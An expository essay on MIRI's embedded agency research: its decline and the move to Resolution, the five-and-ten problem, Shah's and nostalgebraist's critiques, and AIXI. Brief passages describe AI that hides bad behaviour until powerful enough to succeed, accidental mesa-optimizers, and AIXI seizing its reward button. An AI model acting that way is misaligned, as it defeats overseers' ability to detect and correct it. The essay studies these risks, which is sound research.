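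The failure is still relevant to agent foundations. In 2018 Soares had written that the two programmes approached the same confusions from different angles, and that the newer one gave researchers more guidance about what to do next. If the newer one was still too slow, there was little reason to expect the older one to be faster. However, replacing gradient descent was an enormous task, and it was never a goal of agent foundations.

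By 2022 the disappointment extended to all of MIRI's research. Bensinger wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky felt their past efforts had failed and that MIRI had no organisational plan for solving alignment. As he understood them, the research was still producing results, but too slowly to matter before human-level AI arrived. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers forecast when it would arrive, and the median forecast was nine years away. Garrabrant had told Wei Dai that agent foundations was a better bet if there was plenty of time, so anyone who accepted both his view and the poll's median had a reason to expect less from agent foundations.

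In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, with the goal of an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments. According to a footnote in the strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky thought that people should find ways to make themselves smarter before attempting technical alignment. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the change of priorities. She thought that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that could support regulation.

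In its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), published on 14 June, two months after the April newsletter, MIRI set out its campaign to shut down frontier AI development. It also announced that Garrabrant's agent foundations team would leave MIRI at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. The leadership had become pessimistic that agent foundations work would produce significant results in the time available. It had considered giving the team a different focus or sponsoring it as a separate group, but decided against both.

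One reader was surprised that MIRI had stopped paying for agent foundations, reasoning that if MIRI wanted to halt AI development, the halt would create time for such slow research. Bensinger answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and might sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, although he was glad it existed. So besides any concern about deadlines, MIRI's leaders ranked agent foundations below other kinds of research they might support.

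Even so, none of these statements describes an error in the sequence or in the theory behind it. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research "both at MIRI and in the larger field" had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". That judgement applies just as much to the engineers Garrabrant had contrasted with his own team. In a comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraising post, an employee speaking personally still thought that the agent foundations team had clearly been a good bet at the time.

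### After MIRI

When Demski published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he had been out of a job for a little over a month, had not yet secured a grant and had opened a page where supporters could pay for his work directly. He planned to continue much the same research, mainly on tiling, which he framed as the question of when one intelligence can trust another that is at least as clever and that it cannot predict in detail. An answer might show when an AI would preserve its safety-relevant properties as it changed itself, and when people could reasonably trust an AI.

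Demski also offered an explanation for the slow progress that was not among Soares's three. Soares had expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's research, because people would think more freely without worrying about who might use their ideas. Demski had the impression that secrecy had slowed the research significantly by cutting researchers off from feedback. People at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if they discovered something good enough, but it was never clear to him what. If he is right, the way MIRI worked caused part of the failure, and agent foundations research might go faster elsewhere.

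For two years the researchers did not share an organization. Former members and their supporters set up a network to raise money for several of them, but it received only small grants. Then in 2026 Demski, Garrabrant and their former MIRI colleague Sam Eisenstat joined Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni in a new agent foundations team at Resolution, a large nonprofit that supports theoretical and experimental approaches to alignment and is investing heavily in automating the research. Resolution's main grant, described in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, pays for much more than this team. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020.

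Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, recommends "Embedded Agency" as the best way to understand most of the motivation for the team's work. Like Demski and Garrabrant in 2018, he wants curiosity to be one of the motives for the work, because without it researchers easily drift away from the deep confusions they need to resolve. He accepts that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it. The team chose Resolution partly because it wants to try speeding up its research with AI, though Gillen does not know how much that will help.

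## Rohin Shah's doubts about counterfactuals and about relevance to machine learning

Rohin Shah read the sequence as a machine learning researcher. In 2018 he was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest that summarised new research and gave his opinion of it. He discussed each instalment within about a week, often by comparing its puzzle with the behaviour of systems that learn from data. His first doubt was about counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if an agent took an action it does not take. The five-and-ten problem shows why they are difficult.

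### Why the agent takes $5

An agent that wants only money can take a $5 note or a $10 note. In the version by Demski and Garrabrant, the agent and its world are two computer programs that can refer to each other's source code. The world pays out whatever amount the agent picks. Before choosing, the agent spends a long time searching for proofs about what each choice pays. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so pays more than taking the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10.

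It seems that no such proof could exist, yet if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. Let A be the amount the agent takes, U the amount it receives, and Q this statement:

If A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0.

In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. "If A = 10 then U = 0" is therefore true as long as the agent doesn't take the $10. Suppose Q has a proof. The agent will find it, conclude that $5 pays more, and take the $5. It will then receive $5, so the first part of Q is true, and it will not have taken the $10, so the second part is also true. A proof of Q would therefore make Q true.

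That alone does not show that Q has a proof. The missing step is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. It states that if a formal system can prove that a proof of Q would make Q true, then the system can prove Q. With □ standing for "it is provable that", the theorem is:

□(□Q → Q) → □Q

The agent's formal system can reproduce the reasoning about Q, so it can prove Q. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof", but it contains no error. Q is true because the agent acts on it, and more thinking would not change the agent's decision.

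A commenter on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018) found the step from Löb's theorem to this behaviour harder to follow than the rest. The theorem is easier to understand from its proof, which uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, then Q is true." Suppose S has a proof. By checking that proof, the system can prove that S has one, and combining this with S gives a proof of Q. By assumption, if Q has a proof, Q is true. So if S has a proof, Q is true. This is S itself, so the reasoning has proved S, and Q follows.

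Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because the agent takes the $5 only if it finds a proof and takes the $10 by default. A more even-handed agent would look for any proof of what the two choices pay and take the better one. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, since it is easy to prove that each note pays its face value. But if the world is a complicated program that does the same thing, the proof of face value has to work through all the complications, while the spurious proof can skip them and so may be shorter.

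An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a different difficulty. The probability of an outcome B, given an action A, is

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, it assigns zero probability to taking the $10. To work out what would happen if it took the $10, it has to divide zero by zero, which is undefined.

If the agent is slightly unsure which action it will take, the division is possible, but the answer can still be bad. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the path on the left. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. It therefore concludes that going right is a terrible idea, even if the path on the right is pleasant.

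Another remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns from experience that the $10 note is worth $10. This usually works, but Demski and Garrabrant give a counterexample in which an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. A random, one-off theft might pay well, because the interviewer could not have predicted it, but the interviewer would reject an agent whose policy was to steal. The agent's experiments show it what unpredictable thefts bring, which is the wrong information for choosing a policy.

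People easily choose the $10 over the $5, and a reader of MIRI's blog asked why their reasoning was so hard to formalise. Demski replied that people may well have absurd beliefs about the option they reject. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might think they would have to be blind to take the $5. The belief is harmless because they still take the $10. A formal agent can have equally absurd beliefs about the $10 and therefore never take it.

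### Shah's alternative to a correct counterfactual

In *Alignment Newsletter #31*, Shah (2018) called the opening post a great summary and strongly recommended reading all of it. He told subscribers to treat every post in the sequence as one of the week's highlights. But he prefaced his opinions on decision theory and world-models with the warning "Ramblings about topics I haven't thought about much."

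Shah began by comparing three counterfactuals. People cannot say what would follow if 2 + 2 were 3, but they can easily say what would happen if they took the $10. They disagree about what would happen if a country legalised drugs, partly because it isn't clear whether to imagine that public opinion has changed too. These differences made him pessimistic about finding a "correct" counterfactual. He thought that people probably build causal models of some parts of the world, especially their own actions, and that when they disagree about a counterfactual, they are disagreeing about the model.

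Shah acknowledged that this only moves the question to how people build causal models. He guessed that people tend towards simple models, and that the world provides enough evidence for most people to reach similar ones.

Demski and Garrabrant had considered the idea that agents simply invent their counterfactuals. They argued that this would not remove the mystery, because intelligent agents do *something* to make good decisions, and nobody can yet describe it. Shah doubted that there was a single right answer, but they wanted to know how the process works, and his suggestion begins to describe it. His view was therefore closer to theirs than his pessimism suggests.

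Shah also acknowledged that his suggestion, using the ordinary idea of causation, would make an agent get most "Newcomblike" problems wrong. In these problems, something else in the world predicts the agent or behaves as it does. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two copies of one program must each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A causal reasoner treats its twin's choice as already fixed, so it defects, and its twin does the same. Shah was unsure whether this mattered. He could imagine that causal models would explain how to make good decisions in the actual universe but not in general.

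A long exchange in the comments on *Decision Theory* bears on Shah's suggestion, although he took no part in it. A reader proposed that the agent should always leave itself a tiny chance of taking either note. Suppose that chance is 1%, and the agent has a proof that the $5 note pays $5 and the $10 note pays nothing. It takes the $5 note 99% of the time, so it expects an average of $4.95, but it receives an average of $5.05 because the $10 note does pay $10. The supposed proof now leads to a false result, so acting on it no longer makes its conclusion true.

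Garrabrant agreed that a true source of randomness allows an agent to use causal decision theory, the standard theory that judges an action by its effects. But he argued that the reader had stipulated the counterfactual. The method depends on a promise that the agent's random choice changes nothing else in the world, and making that promise already separates the agent from its environment.

He gave an example in which the separation is harder to make. An agent with some chance *p* of taking the $10 has a twin with the same source code, and both get nothing if their choices differ. The agent can prove that its twin will make the same choice, which makes its average payoff 5 + 5*p* dollars, so it should take the $10. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove that the twin will take the $5, which makes the average payoff 5 − 5*p* dollars, so it should take the $5. If it falls back on the $5 whenever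 its proofs conflict, both twins take the $5, as the second proof concluded. The reader answered that each twin has its own source of randomness, so neither can prove that they will always match, and both can safely take the $10. They did not settle the matter.

Garrabrant's other example was a game of matching pennies against a predictor that knows the probability *p* that the agent will choose heads, but not its final choice. The agent wins if the two choices match, so the predictor always picks the side the agent is less likely to choose. The agent's chance of winning is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is highest when *p* is one half. An agent that assumed its winnings rose or fell steadily with *p* would choose one side every time and always lose. The reader replied that the agent could treat each probability as a separate action, which gives the right answer. But the agent then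 has to know that the predictor is responding to its probabilities and not to its final choice, and Garrabrant argued that nobody had explained how it would find that out.

Both examples involve something that predicts or copies the agent. In cases without such a predictor or copy, Garrabrant's concession supports Shah's view that a causal model is good enough.

### The problem that troubled him most

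Shah was more worried about world-models. He said the grain-of-truth problem was among those that confused him most. Demski and Garrabrant use that name only for players reasoning about one another, but Shah applied it to any agent that lacks a true hypothesis. Machine-learning researchers call this lack misspecification, and he knew that it could lead to very bad results.

For decision theory, Shah could name "approximate in-practice solutions". A system could learn a causal model, or learn from experience which ways of making decisions tend to work, and neither method would obviously fail in a larger system. He was less sure what an agent should do when the right hypothesis is missing from its list. Once a Bayesian agent has evidence against every hypothesis it has, it uses the one it has disproved least, which is probably not a good one. A logical agent gets an error. Shah could only guess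 that reinforcement learning with a learned model of the environment "doesn't obviously fail if you scale up". In this method, a system uses trial and error to learn both what to do and how its surroundings work.

Shah returned to the problem in his next newsletter, on 12 November, after Demski and Garrabrant had added their slides on it. He illustrated it with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which an agent predicts its opponent's move and plays the move that beats it. If the opponent can predict this, it will change its move, and the agent's prediction will be wrong. Shah noted that game theory avoids the paradox by separating the players from their environment, much as dualistic theories do. MIRI researchers had handled the self-reference with what they called reflective oracles, but their solution still assumed agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs.

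Robust delegation was closest to Shah's own research on how a person can get an AI to act on their behalf. He had many thoughts about it but said they would take a while to untangle. He hoped to write some of them up in the value learning sequence he was compiling for the Alignment Forum.

Shah doubted one part of subsystem alignment and accepted the other. In a comment under Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), he objected that the first part assumes an agent's components will have long-term goals. When he writes the newsletter, he pursues a subgoal and rarely thinks about his wider aims, yet he doesn't keep rechecking every word until the moment he sends it. He suggested that a component could likewise have limited time, a limited set of actions or only "normal" strategies. This answers the worry about the stair-building component if designers know how to impose such limits.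 It doesn't help with optimizers that a search produces by accident, which Shah agreed quite strongly were likely and could be catastrophic.

Responding to the afterword, Shah supported research driven by curiosity but was less confident than MIRI seemed to be that intelligence has a clean formulation. Richard Ngo shared this doubt. Even so, Shah wouldn't have wanted everyone at MIRI to switch to applied alignment research.

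### The short-timelines objection

A critic raised the question of relevance more directly in the comments under Bensinger's post "Comment on decision theory". The critic claimed "with some confidence" that updateless decision theory and logical induction have little to do with understanding AlphaGo or OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2. In the critic's view, standard machine-learning ideas explain those systems better. The critic also made a claim about the first powerful AI systems, but said it would be false if research on embedded agency succeeded and significantly influenced how those systems were developed.

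Another commenter accepted the claim about AlphaGo but thought it proved little. Older theories, including probability theory, game theory and causal decision theory, greatly influence how people build such systems. The commenter therefore wanted to know whether a theory of embedded agency could be as successful as those theories and then as influential, probably after a shorter delay.

Shah replied that he would be surprised by such influence if powerful AI arrived soon, and unsure about it if powerful AI was a long way off. The history of game theory supports this caution. John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, the central result about two-player zero-sum games, in 1928, almost 90 years before DeepMind built AlphaZero. Even if a theory of embedded agency spread several times faster, it could still come too late to influence powerful AI.

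The critic then asked when neglecting agent foundations would do harm. If nobody can build powerful AI without the theory, neglecting it for now does little harm, because nobody can build the dangerous systems before the theory exists. The worrying case is that developers can build powerful AI without the theory, and doing so leads to catastrophe. The other commenter found this sensible and explained that they had been annoyed by an apparent implication that advanced AI wouldn't use updateless decision theory because AlphaGo didn't.

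The critic's first case is less safe than it sounds, because developers who needed the theory to make AI work might learn only the parts they needed for that, and not the parts that would help them control the result. But the second case is the one that worried Demski and Garrabrant in their afterword, so they and the critic agree about which danger matters.

They disagree about whether the research could avert it. Developers who can build powerful AI without a theory don't need to wait for one. Researchers would have to finish it early and then persuade developers to use it, which might mean giving up some speed or performance. The objection is strong because it holds even if Demski and Garrabrant are right about every puzzle. But it depends on a forecast about timing, and on developers having no other reason to slow down.

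### When an approximation stops being good enough

In his newsletter, Shah also raised the possibility that developers will do well enough with approximations and never need the theory. He wrote that certain methods "do not obviously fail" as systems grow, meaning only that he knew of no reason to expect failure. He did not conclude that the theory was unnecessary, which would require knowing what happens to an approximation's errors as a system becomes more capable.

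Some errors shrink as an agent gathers data, but others persist however much it gathers. An agent that has often taken both notes knows what each is worth, and further experience makes it more certain. But the coin-watcher with three false hypotheses never settles on an answer, and the would-be security guard can experiment with theft for years and grow more confident in a figure that does not apply to its policy.

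Greater capability can also make a small error matter more. Shah's newsletter of 12 November summarised an argument by Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt about programs that infer what people want from their behaviour. Such a program might see a student studying all the time and conclude that the student enjoys it, when the student really wants a good grade. Shah thought a program with this mistaken belief would probably still predict the student's behaviour with 99% accuracy, so testing its predictions would hardly reveal the error. A weak assistant with this belief might recommend another textbook, while a very powerful one might arrange for the student to do nothing but study.

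Newcomblike problems, for which Shah made an exception, are also less unusual for software than for people. Developers can run thousands of copies of one program, and they test some copies to predict how others will behave. An AI system may therefore often interact with agents that predict or resemble it. Its mistakes in these situations would not necessarily be dangerous. Two programs that fail to cooperate get a worse result for themselves, which may be better for people if the programs' goals are bad.

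How much either side has to prove depends on the decision. Before releasing a powerful system, a developer should have to show that its approximations will hold. The absence of an obvious failure is not enough. A researcher deciding what to study has to choose among many possible dangers, so Demski and Garrabrant need to give some reason to think that their theory would prevent a failure that other work would miss. They have not done so for the five-and-ten problem. They write that they do not expect intelligent machines inferring their own actions to be a big problem, and that the example is meant to expose a confusion about how choice works.

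Shah expected approximations to be good enough mainly because people would notice when they weren't. He explained this in *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those then working to reduce the risk did nothing more. He called the figure extremely rough and worried that it was overconfident.

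Shah gave the most weight to the argument that AI would improve gradually. He expected systems twice as capable as people to come before systems three or four times as capable. AI systems would then fail in lesser ways before they could fail in ways that killed everyone, and researchers would fix the underlying faults. As a precedent, he cited the large amount of research on fairness that followed the discovery that AI systems were treating people unfairly. He put the chance of disaster at about 70% or more if AI instead jumped from below human level to 10,000 times human level within a week, though he had even less confidence in that number.

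He also expected more capable systems to be easier to understand, because they would use concepts that people find useful, such as objects, three-dimensional space and deception. He doubted that an AI would divide neatly into a goal and a general intelligence that pursues it. Many arguments for catastrophe assume this division, so he trusted them less, but he said his doubt was not itself an argument for safety.

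These views put him at odds with MIRI on several points. He thought it would be basically impossible to prove that an AI was beneficial, which he suspected was MIRI's goal. He also leaned towards the economist Robin Hanson's view that intelligence is a messy collection of methods for particular tasks. He had never managed to resolve this disagreement with anyone and predicted that more conversations wouldn't help much.

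In the interview, though, he also shared much of the sequence's concern. He gave a 30–40% chance that developers would create artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) within two decades using something like existing methods. If they did, he thought it about 70% likely that the result would be a mesa-optimizer, the accidental product that Demski and Garrabrant warn about. He explained the idea with a search for a program that plays noughts and crosses. At first, the search finds programs with simple rules, such as taking the centre square. Eventually it finds one that does its own searching, working through every possible continuation of the game and picking a move that can't lose.

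Gradual progress gives people time to correct failures that appear while AI is still weak, but it offers less protection against failures that begin only once a system is strong enough to get away with them. Shah, by then head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, acknowledged this in an interview that Wiblin recorded for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in December 2025. An AI might do nothing suspicious until it had the power to succeed, so safety methods developed on weaker systems would have to keep working on stronger ones. He still thought that researchers could study many of the underlying problems in advance, and that ordinary methods would probably prevent a catastrophe. But he did not think the good behaviour of existing models was much evidence for this, because people could still follow those models' reasoning, and he had originally worried about AI whose reasoning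 they could not follow.

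## Nostalgebraist's argument that ideal theories cannot guide embedded agents

Shah wondered whether approximations to ideal reasoning would be good enough. In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubted that good practical methods approximate the ideal at all. He first made the argument in a comment on "Embedded World-Models", then published it as a separate post on 4 November 2018. Nostalgebraist (2017) had already written a long critique of the Bayesianism popular on LessWrong.

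Nostalgebraist was responding to a passage in which Demski and Garrabrant wish for a theory of rational belief for agents inside the world, with foundations about as strong as those Bayesian theory gives dualistic agents. He thought no one could reasonably want this. In his view, such theories get nearly all their content by judging agents from a level above them, which an agent inside the world cannot reach.

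### A search that no agent can run

Let S be the set of strategies that an agent could actually carry out. Its observations, *x*, give it some information about which of them are good. The ideal rule, R, is to find the best member of S in the light of those observations and follow it:

R(x) = the strategy s in S with the highest score on x

Most theories soften this into a weighted average, in which strategies that have done better count for more. Either way, R can compete with the best strategy in S, because it has access to all of them.

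For prediction, the coin-watcher's guarantee extends from three hypotheses to every member of S. R can do worse than any strategy in S by at most a fixed amount, which depends on that strategy's starting weight.

The difficulty is that R is usually not in S. In Solomonoff induction, the part of AIXI that makes predictions, S contains every computable predictor. R averages over them all, halving a predictor's weight for each extra bit in its program. A predictor with a 1,000-bit program can therefore outperform R by at most 1,000 bits in total, however much data arrives.

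In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that explains why no program can match this. For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, we can build a string by running the program at each step and writing down the digit it assigns the lower probability. The program never gives the true digit more than an even chance, so it loses at least one bit at every step. But the procedure for building the string is also a program, so some other program predicts every digit correctly, and the difference between their total losses grows forever. R's guarantee rules out such a difference, so R cannot be a program. This also answers a commenter under MIRI's "Embedded World-Models", who thought it made no sense for R to be uncomputable when every member of S is computable.

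Logical induction, MIRI's method for giving probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, has the same structure on a smaller scale. It works like a betting market in which the traders are programs that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the task. The algorithm R sets the prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A computer can run R, but R takes longer than polynomial time, so it is not one of the strategies it competes with. Nostalgebraist gave ordinary Bayesian theory, in which the agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, as a third example, but conceded that it fits the pattern less well.

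Any agent that someone can build and run is a single strategy in S. Nostalgebraist concluded that everything a designer could usefully put into an agent is already "hidden inside" one of these strategies, and that R adds only what no agent can do. For example, if it is useful to average several models and penalise complicated ones, a program that does both is already on Solomonoff's list, along with programs that do neither. Solomonoff induction describes the further advantage of averaging over every possible program, which no agent can do.

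### Chess players and series for π

Defenders of ideal theories often say that a good agent approximates the ideal. Nostalgebraist thought this was like saying that a chess champion approximates a rule of polling every possible player for a move and giving more weight to those with better records. The champion will often choose the move that the rule would produce, but she polls nobody, and the rule doesn't describe how she chooses her moves.

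A commenter accused Nostalgebraist of confusing behaviour with implementation. Engineers call neural networks "universal function approximators" because of their outputs, whatever happens inside them. A network can thus approximate an XOR gate, a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, without being built like one. Nostalgebraist replied that the difference between behaviour and implementation was his point, because an ideal that specifies only behaviour cannot explain why one implementation comes close to that behaviour and another does not.

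*Against strong bayesianism* illustrates the same difficulty using Blockhead, an imaginary machine that gives the right answer to every input it will receive for the next million years. Blockhead would act just like an ideal superintelligence, but it would do nothing like reasoning, so studying it would be a poor way to understand advanced AI.

In the comments under MIRI's post, he added a mathematical version of the argument. People can often describe the same optimum in several ways, and each description leads to its own series of approximations. He had illustrated this elsewhere with different series for π. Two well-known ones, the Leibniz series and the Nilakantha series, make the point clearly:

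π = 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + 4/9 − …

π = 3 + 4/(2×3×4) − 4/(4×5×6) + 4/(6×7×8) − 4/(8×9×10) + …

Both converge to π, about 3.1416, but they differ greatly if stopped early. The 3 counts as the first term of the Nilakantha series.

| Terms | Leibniz | Nilakantha |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0000 | 3.0000 |
| 2 | 2.6667 | 3.1667 |
| 3 | 3.4667 | 3.1333 |
| 4 | 2.8952 | 3.1452 |
| 5 | 3.3397 | 3.1397 |

After five terms, the Leibniz series is wrong by about 0.2 and the Nilakantha series by about 0.002. The Leibniz series, which *The Gregory-Leibniz Series* describes as converging "very slowly", needs more than 500 terms to match that accuracy. Both sums are shortened versions of π, so that fact can't explain why one is more accurate.

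The two series are also closely related. After *n* terms, the Nilakantha sum equals the Leibniz sum minus 1/*n* if *n* is odd, or plus 1/*n* if *n* is even. At five terms, the correction is 0.2, which turns 3.3397 into 3.1397. The correction shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so someone who studied only the limit would never find the feature that makes one series so much better.

In the same way, two programs might both become Solomonoff induction if they had unlimited time and memory, but that would not show which makes better predictions after an hour on a laptop. Approximating Solomonoff induction is in one respect worse than approximating π. Each computable approximation has to rule out some computable patterns, and two approximations may rule out different ones. The same evidence can then drive them towards complete disagreement.

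### Shortened searches that work

One commenter replied with the example of minimax search, the theoretically perfect way to play chess. A minimax program follows every possible line of play to the end of the game, then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position and 80 moves in a game, counting both players, there are roughly 10¹²³ lines of play. Practical programs look only a few moves ahead and then use an evaluation function to quickly estimate who is winning, and they still play well.

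Another commenter suggested considering only three or four promising moves at each step and looking four or five steps ahead. Considering four moves at each of five steps gives 1,024 lines of play, compared with about 52 million when considering all 35 moves at each step.

Minimax is a good example of an ideal rule that led to a practical design. It searches over moves, so a program that searches fewer moves still does some of what the ideal program does. The rule about consulting all chess players, however, searches over whole players, and a single player at a board does none of that searching. Nostalgebraist found it strange that the ideal likewise requires an agent to optimize over every procedure it could follow, including every procedure for optimizing.

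Being derived from minimax also does not explain why the shortened search plays well. Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some games, searching further ahead with an imperfect evaluation function leads to worse moves, even though each extra step brings the program closer to full minimax. In chess, searching further usually helps. The ideal rule is the same in both cases, so the explanation must come from chess and its evaluation functions. This reply therefore does not refute Nostalgebraist's argument about series.

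The same commenter guessed that solutions to very general problems must look something like brute-force search, and that the best approach might therefore be a limited search over simple strategies with a lot of computing power. Nostalgebraist said this could be right, but that he was not arguing about which algorithms to use.

Attempts to scale down AIXI have been less successful than those in chess. Hutter's AIXI-tl considers only programs up to a fixed length that finish within a fixed time. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible programs of 300 bits (less than 40 characters of text), far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In another LessWrong discussion, someone argued that a scaled-down Solomonoff inductor would be useless even with the whole observable universe as its computer, whereas a mechanical computer of the kind Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century could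 have beaten some beginners at chess.

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues published a more practical descendant, a Monte Carlo version of AIXI. It replaces the list of all programs with much simpler models that predict what comes next from recent observations, and samples possible futures instead of examining them all. According to *AIXI, Solomonoff induction, and the mathematics of universal intelligence*, it does reasonably well in simple environments such as the video game Pac-Man, but does not scale to the problems that researchers now work on.

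This version of AIXI weakens nostalgebraist's case. The guarantee for weighted averages holds for any list of predictors, including one a computer can handle. If the list is small enough, an agent can actually do R, and designers can borrow the technique from the ideal theory. He could fairly answer that he had already called model averaging a good idea, and that the proof for a small list doesn't need to mention all possible programs. The ideal theory is also little help in choosing the list. Veness and colleagues used a family of models for which programmers already had a fast way to calculate the average.

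### What general theories are good for

The commenter who had raised the XOR gate compared dismissing AIXI to saying "we don't need fluid dynamics, we just need airplanes". His example was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. No program can calculate it for every string. He credited the theory with showing that no method can compress every file without losing information, and pointed out that people still zip files every day.

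A simple counting argument proves the result about compression. There are 2*ⁿ* strings of *n* bits but only 2*ⁿ* − 1 shorter strings, so any compressor that shortened all of them would have to give two strings the same code. Similarly, Putnam's argument shows that for any predictor there is some regular pattern it will never learn. Nostalgebraist therefore went too far when he wrote that the only things to learn from an ideal theory are things that cannot fit into a practical strategy. By studying R, people can discover limits that apply to every member of S. In his replies he was more careful and said he meant only a specific type of general theory and a specific type of practical value.

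The commenter's second example came from computer vision. Working out how a depth camera moves through a scene is very hard when applying the ideal theory directly. It takes little computation if the engineer assumes that two successive scans differ mainly by a simple geometric transformation, such as a shift or a rotation. If the system later behaves oddly, the engineer can start by checking that assumption. This is a sensible way to use an ideal, but the ideal here is an exact statement of the problem, not an instruction to search through all possible camera-tracking programs. The method takes little computation because the engineer has added knowledge about scenes and cameras.

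The commenter also preferred to define intelligence from outside the environment because planning can be separated from acting in many problems. For example, a computer might spend all night planning the routes that mail truck drivers follow in the morning. But the computer has to finish by morning, so its planning method still has to be in S.

A researcher on LessWrong gave a better reason to assume unlimited computing power when asking how an AI could infer its operator's values from the operator's behaviour. Nobody knew how to do this even with an imaginary device that could find the best program to explain any data, so it seemed silly to make the problem harder by limiting the device. Nostalgebraist's argument does not apply to this use of ideals. For example, AIXI would seize its reward button because of what it is trying to maximize, and a designer can learn from this without being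 able to copy AIXI's way of searching.

### AIXI among its equals

Nostalgebraist conceded more to another commenter, who said that AIXI-like agents can be embedded in uncomputable worlds, so his argument was about limited resources and had little to do with embeddedness. He first answered that the same pattern would appear one level up. If a world contains things as powerful as AIXI, then some of the strategies available in it are uncomputable, and AIXI does not search those. The rule that does search them would be a new R, which AIXI could not implement, just as an ordinary program cannot implement AIXI. But he admitted that the pattern might stop at some level where R is a member of S. The commenter then pointed him to research on reflective oracles, in which this happens.

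In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, such as whether a program will output 1 with a probability greater than one half. It may answer at random when the true probability is exactly the one in the question. This lets it withstand Putnam's trick, in which a program queries the oracle about itself and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answers this program by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the random answer is allowed.

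Agents with a reflective oracle can make predictions about worlds that contain one another. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) takes S to be a class of strategies that an agent could carry out with such an oracle. If every player's strategy is in S, then S also contains a Bayes-optimal strategy for each player, meaning one that earns the most on average according to that player's own beliefs. Here R is a member of S, which is the case he had thought merely conceivable.

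*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) explains that Bayes-optimal agents do not always learn to act optimally. In some environments a single wrong action causes a permanent loss, and an agent that wrongly expects such a loss from a safe action will never try it and find out that it is safe. An alternative is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The randomness makes the agent explore enough to learn.

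If all the agents use Thompson sampling, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε above zero, meaning that eventually no agent could gain more than ε by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs. The commenter had told nostalgebraist that "Embedded AIXIs converge on Nash equilibrium", which was "optimal enough". In environments the agents have to learn about, the guarantee covers these randomising variants of AIXI but not AIXI's own way of choosing actions.

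He thanked the commenter and said he had not known about the results. He had seen some of the papers but had assumed they mattered only to game theory, and now thought they were very relevant to his concerns. Neither he nor the commenter thought the results had much relevance to the actual world, where agents have no oracle. The best a real program can do is keep revising its guesses about the oracle's answers. The guesses eventually settle, but the program can never determine when they have.

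### Two meanings of "embedded"

The exchange left them disagreeing about the definition of an embedded agent. In the text version of "Embedded World-Models", Demski and Garrabrant write that embedded agents need "resource-limited, logically uncertain updates" and that they are "non-Bayesian". Neither is true of reflective AIXI, the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle. Nostalgebraist complained that the sequence seemed to make limited resources part of the definition, although the purpose of reflective AIXI was to put AIXI inside a world with others like it. He wanted Demski and Garrabrant to clarify this.

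Nostalgebraist suggested that "a theory of rationality for embedded agents" could mean either a theory with consequences for agents as powerful as its own ideal, or one with consequences for agents of any power, however low. Reflective AIXI is the first kind. It explains why reflective AIXI is well designed, but it cannot explain why a real robot might or might not be.

The complaint is partly fair. Demski and Garrabrant do state the assumption, since one of the four ways Emmy differs from Alexei is that she is smaller than her world. But they often write as if an agent could not have a true hypothesis about its world simply because it is part of that world. Reflective AIXI can have one, even when the world contains agents reasoning about it. Limits on computing power therefore cause much of the trouble that they attribute to being inside the world.

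However, reflective AIXI is embedded in only some of the ways Emmy is. It solves the problem of predicting agents as capable as itself, but does not address the problem of being made of the same material as everything else. It still receives observations and sends out actions through fixed channels, and nothing in its world can damage or rewrite its reasoning.

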